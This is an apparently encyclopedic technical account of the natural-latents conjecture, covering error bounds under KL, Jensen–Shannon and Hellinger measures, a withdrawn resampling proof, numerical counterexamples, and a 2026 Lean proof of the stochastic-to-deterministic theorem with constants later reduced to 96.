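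- zero for X2 → X1 → Λ*,
- at most (2√ε1 + √ε2)² for X1 → X2 → Λ*,
- at most (2√ε1 + √δ)² for X1 ← Λ* → X2.

Each is at most 5(ε1 + ε2 + δ). If all three original errors equal ε, the two nonzero bounds are 9ε, the same constant as in the failed theorem. The repaired theorem covers more than the original post, which claimed a bound only for redundancy.

For the lost messages, the JS error is about 0.62a before resampling and the remaining redundancy error is about 0.56a afterwards, however long the messages are. An outcome with probability q under one distribution and zero under the other contributes only q/2 bits to JS, while its contribution to KL divergence can be infinite.

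### What the change of measure costs

A proof can switch from KL to JS at any point, because

JS(P ‖ Q) ≤ ½ KL(P ‖ Q).

The midpoint M minimizes the average divergence from P and Q, and replacing M with Q gives the right-hand side. *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025) derives the tight version of this comparison, a lower bound on KL as a function of JS. Therefore, if both redundancy errors are at most ε in KL, the remaining redundancy error after resampling is at most 4.5ε in JS.

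A JS bound can't be converted back to a KL bound without further assumptions. For example, with a = 0.0001 and 10,000-bit messages, the resampled latent's redundancy error is about 0.00006 bits in JS and half a bit in KL. Every later step then has to use JS, but most of the earlier bounds depend on the sum identity. JS has no such identity, since the midpoint of two distributions that fit a diagram usually doesn't fit that diagram.

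Reversing a covered arrow leaves P_G unchanged, so it leaves the error unchanged under any measure. But the general proof that valid one-premise steps add no error doesn't work for JS, because P_G is the closest fitting distribution in KL and not necessarily in JS.

The Frankenstein rule has a JS version with a worse constant. Let ji be the average JS between P(Vi | all earlier variables) and P(Vi | parents of Vi).

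- Start from P and replace its factors by those of P_G one at a time, beginning with the last variable. Replacing the factor of Vi moves the distribution by √ji, so d(P,P_G) is at most the sum of the √ji.
- Conversely, each √ji is at most 2d(P,P_G). To see this, marginalize out everything after Vi, and then replace P_G's distribution over the variables before Vi by P's. Neither distance in this path exceeds d(P,P_G).

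If several diagrams over n variables share a common order and each has a JS error of at most ε, any combination of their parent sets has an error of at most 4(n − 1)²ε. For two diagrams over five variables, that is 64ε, compared with 2ε in KL. The bound is uniform and linear in ε, but it soon becomes too loose to be useful in a proof with several such steps.

Squared Hellinger distance is the other candidate. The third step of the failed proof works for it directly, so resampling has a factor of 9 there too, and the argument for the Frankenstein rule carries over unchanged. There is also a partial substitute for the sum identity. Daskalakis and Pan proved that if two distributions both factor along the same diagram, the squared Hellinger distance between them is at most the sum of the squared distances for each variable together with its parents. This helps to compare two agents' models that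 share a diagram, but not to bound a diagram's error, because there P fits the diagram only approximately. P is guaranteed to fit only a complete diagram exactly, and in that case the last variable and its parents include every variable, so one term of the sum is already the whole distance.

Neither alternative has quite the same meaning as KL divergence. Commenters on Lorell's post argued for keeping KL because it measures the penalty for predicting or compressing data with the wrong distribution, and minds should tend to prefer models that keep this penalty low. Lorell left open whether to switch. JS has a practical meaning through total variation distance. *Jensen–Shannon divergence and the variation distance* relates the two, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(1.39 · JS). A JS error of 0.0001 bits therefore changes the probability of any event by at most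 1.2 percentage points, though an error that small can still matter a lot for rare outcomes with enormous consequences.

Wentworth and Lorell also considered measuring errors only on the observed variables, by summing out the latent before taking the divergence. Someone pointed out in a reply that this makes the redundancy conditions trivial. Summing Λ out of P(X1,X2) · P(Λ|X1) gives back P(X1,X2), so every latent would satisfy them.

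### The withdrawn proof and the evidence that followed

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* used resampling as the first of two stages and claimed that errors of ε lead to errors of about 9ε. Resampling made one redundancy condition exact. The proof then considered a Pareto-optimal latent, one where no error can fall without another rising, and used the equations for such an optimum to derive that certain values of the latent give exactly the same predictions. Merging those values would leave a deterministic latent.

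The proof needed the exact redundancy condition. In numerical experiments, latents that were optimal without it often lacked the structure needed for the merging. The JS repair doesn't restore the proof either, because the second stage differentiates KL errors. Wentworth and Lorell had already declared the bounty closed because they had solved the problem themselves, as they thought, and they retracted the announcement.

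The conjecture remained open after the proof failed, and the counterexamples to resampling did not refute it. In the example with lost messages, Λ is itself deterministic, with H(Λ|X1) = 2a and H(Λ|X2) = 0.

Harwood observed that a constant and a copy of either variable are always available as deterministic latents. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X1;X2). The only error for a copy of X1 is H(X1|X2), and for a copy of X2 it is H(X2|X1). So some deterministic latent always has a total error of at most the smallest of these three quantities. Copies work well when X1 and X2 nearly determine each other, and constants work well when they are nearly independent.

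The hard cases lie in between, such as when X1 and X2 are fair bits that disagree 11% of the time. Their mutual information and both conditional entropies are all 0.50 bits, and no deterministic latent has a smaller error than that. A stochastic latent Λ has a smaller error if it is a fair coin toss when the bits disagree and matches them 95% of the time when they agree.

| Error in bits | Constant | Copy of X1 | Stochastic latent |
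|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0.50 | 0 | 0.070 |
| Redundancy given X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.103 |
| Redundancy given X2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.103 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.275 |

The ratio of the totals is 1.82. Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, found no worse ratio for any pair of bits. For variables with three values each, the largest credible ratio in their searches was about 1.79, although the optimizer often got stuck in local optima. Their proof for two fair bits is complete except for the claim that their stochastic latent is globally optimal.

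They hoped to prove the general conjecture by showing that every stochastic latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of Harwood's three quantities. A commenter showed that this can't work. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k random bits that have their first k bits in common. All three quantities equal k bits, but the shared half is a natural latent with no error. A general proof therefore needs deterministic latents that keep part of a variable and discard the rest. Another attempt treated stochastic latents as random mixtures of deterministic ones. KL divergence is convex, so mixing can only lower the average redundancy error, and a proof would have to bound that reduction. The bounds Harwood and Gillen obtained became useless as the probabilities approached zero.

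### The theorem of August 2026

Harwood and Gillen suggested in January 2026 that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two. Lorell settled it seven months later, after working with language models for about a month to produce a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem covers any two observed variables with finitely many values, and its first constant was C = 1,771. Lorell's proof also settles a version of the conjecture that someone else had already written independently in Lean.

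Later contributions, also made with heavy use of AI, reduced the constant C to 698 and then to 96. C must be at least 1.948, so the ratio of 1.82 for pairs of bits isn't the worst case. Other Lean proofs extend the theorem to any number of observed variables, with a constant that depends on that number.

With C = 96, if a stochastic natural latent has errors that add up to 0.001 bits, then a deterministic one exists whose errors add up to at most 0.096 bits. This bound is uniform and linear in KL divergence, so it combines with the other rules without any change of measure. If the true constant is near 2, as Lorell expects, the bound would fall to about 0.002 bits.

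The deterministic latent Γ is also closely related to the original Λ. Since Λ mediates and Γ is redundant, the mediator theorem gives

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ δ + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2),

so Γ is nearly a function of Λ. An agent with a stochastic natural latent can thus read off a deterministic one from it, once she knows which function to use. The theorem guarantees that a suitable Γ exists, but nobody has yet turned the proof into a readable account or a simple recipe for Γ.

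The bound applies to the sum of the errors, and a proof can't treat it as a separate bound on each. For example, if Γ must mediate at least as well as Λ, its redundancy errors may not be within a constant factor of Λ's. Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that disagree with probability q, and let Λ be a copy of X1 with probability t and otherwise blank. Its mediation error is (1 − t) · I(X1;X2), and its redundancy errors add up to t · h(q), where h(q) is the entropy of a bit with probabilities q and 1 − q. A constant mediates worse than Λ, so the requirement excludes it. Every other deterministic function of X1 and X2 has total redundancy error of at least h(q), which is 1/t times that of Λ, and t can be arbitrarily small. A constant easily satisfies the actual theorem when t is small, because its total error, I(X1;X2), is then only slightly larger than Λ's mediation error.
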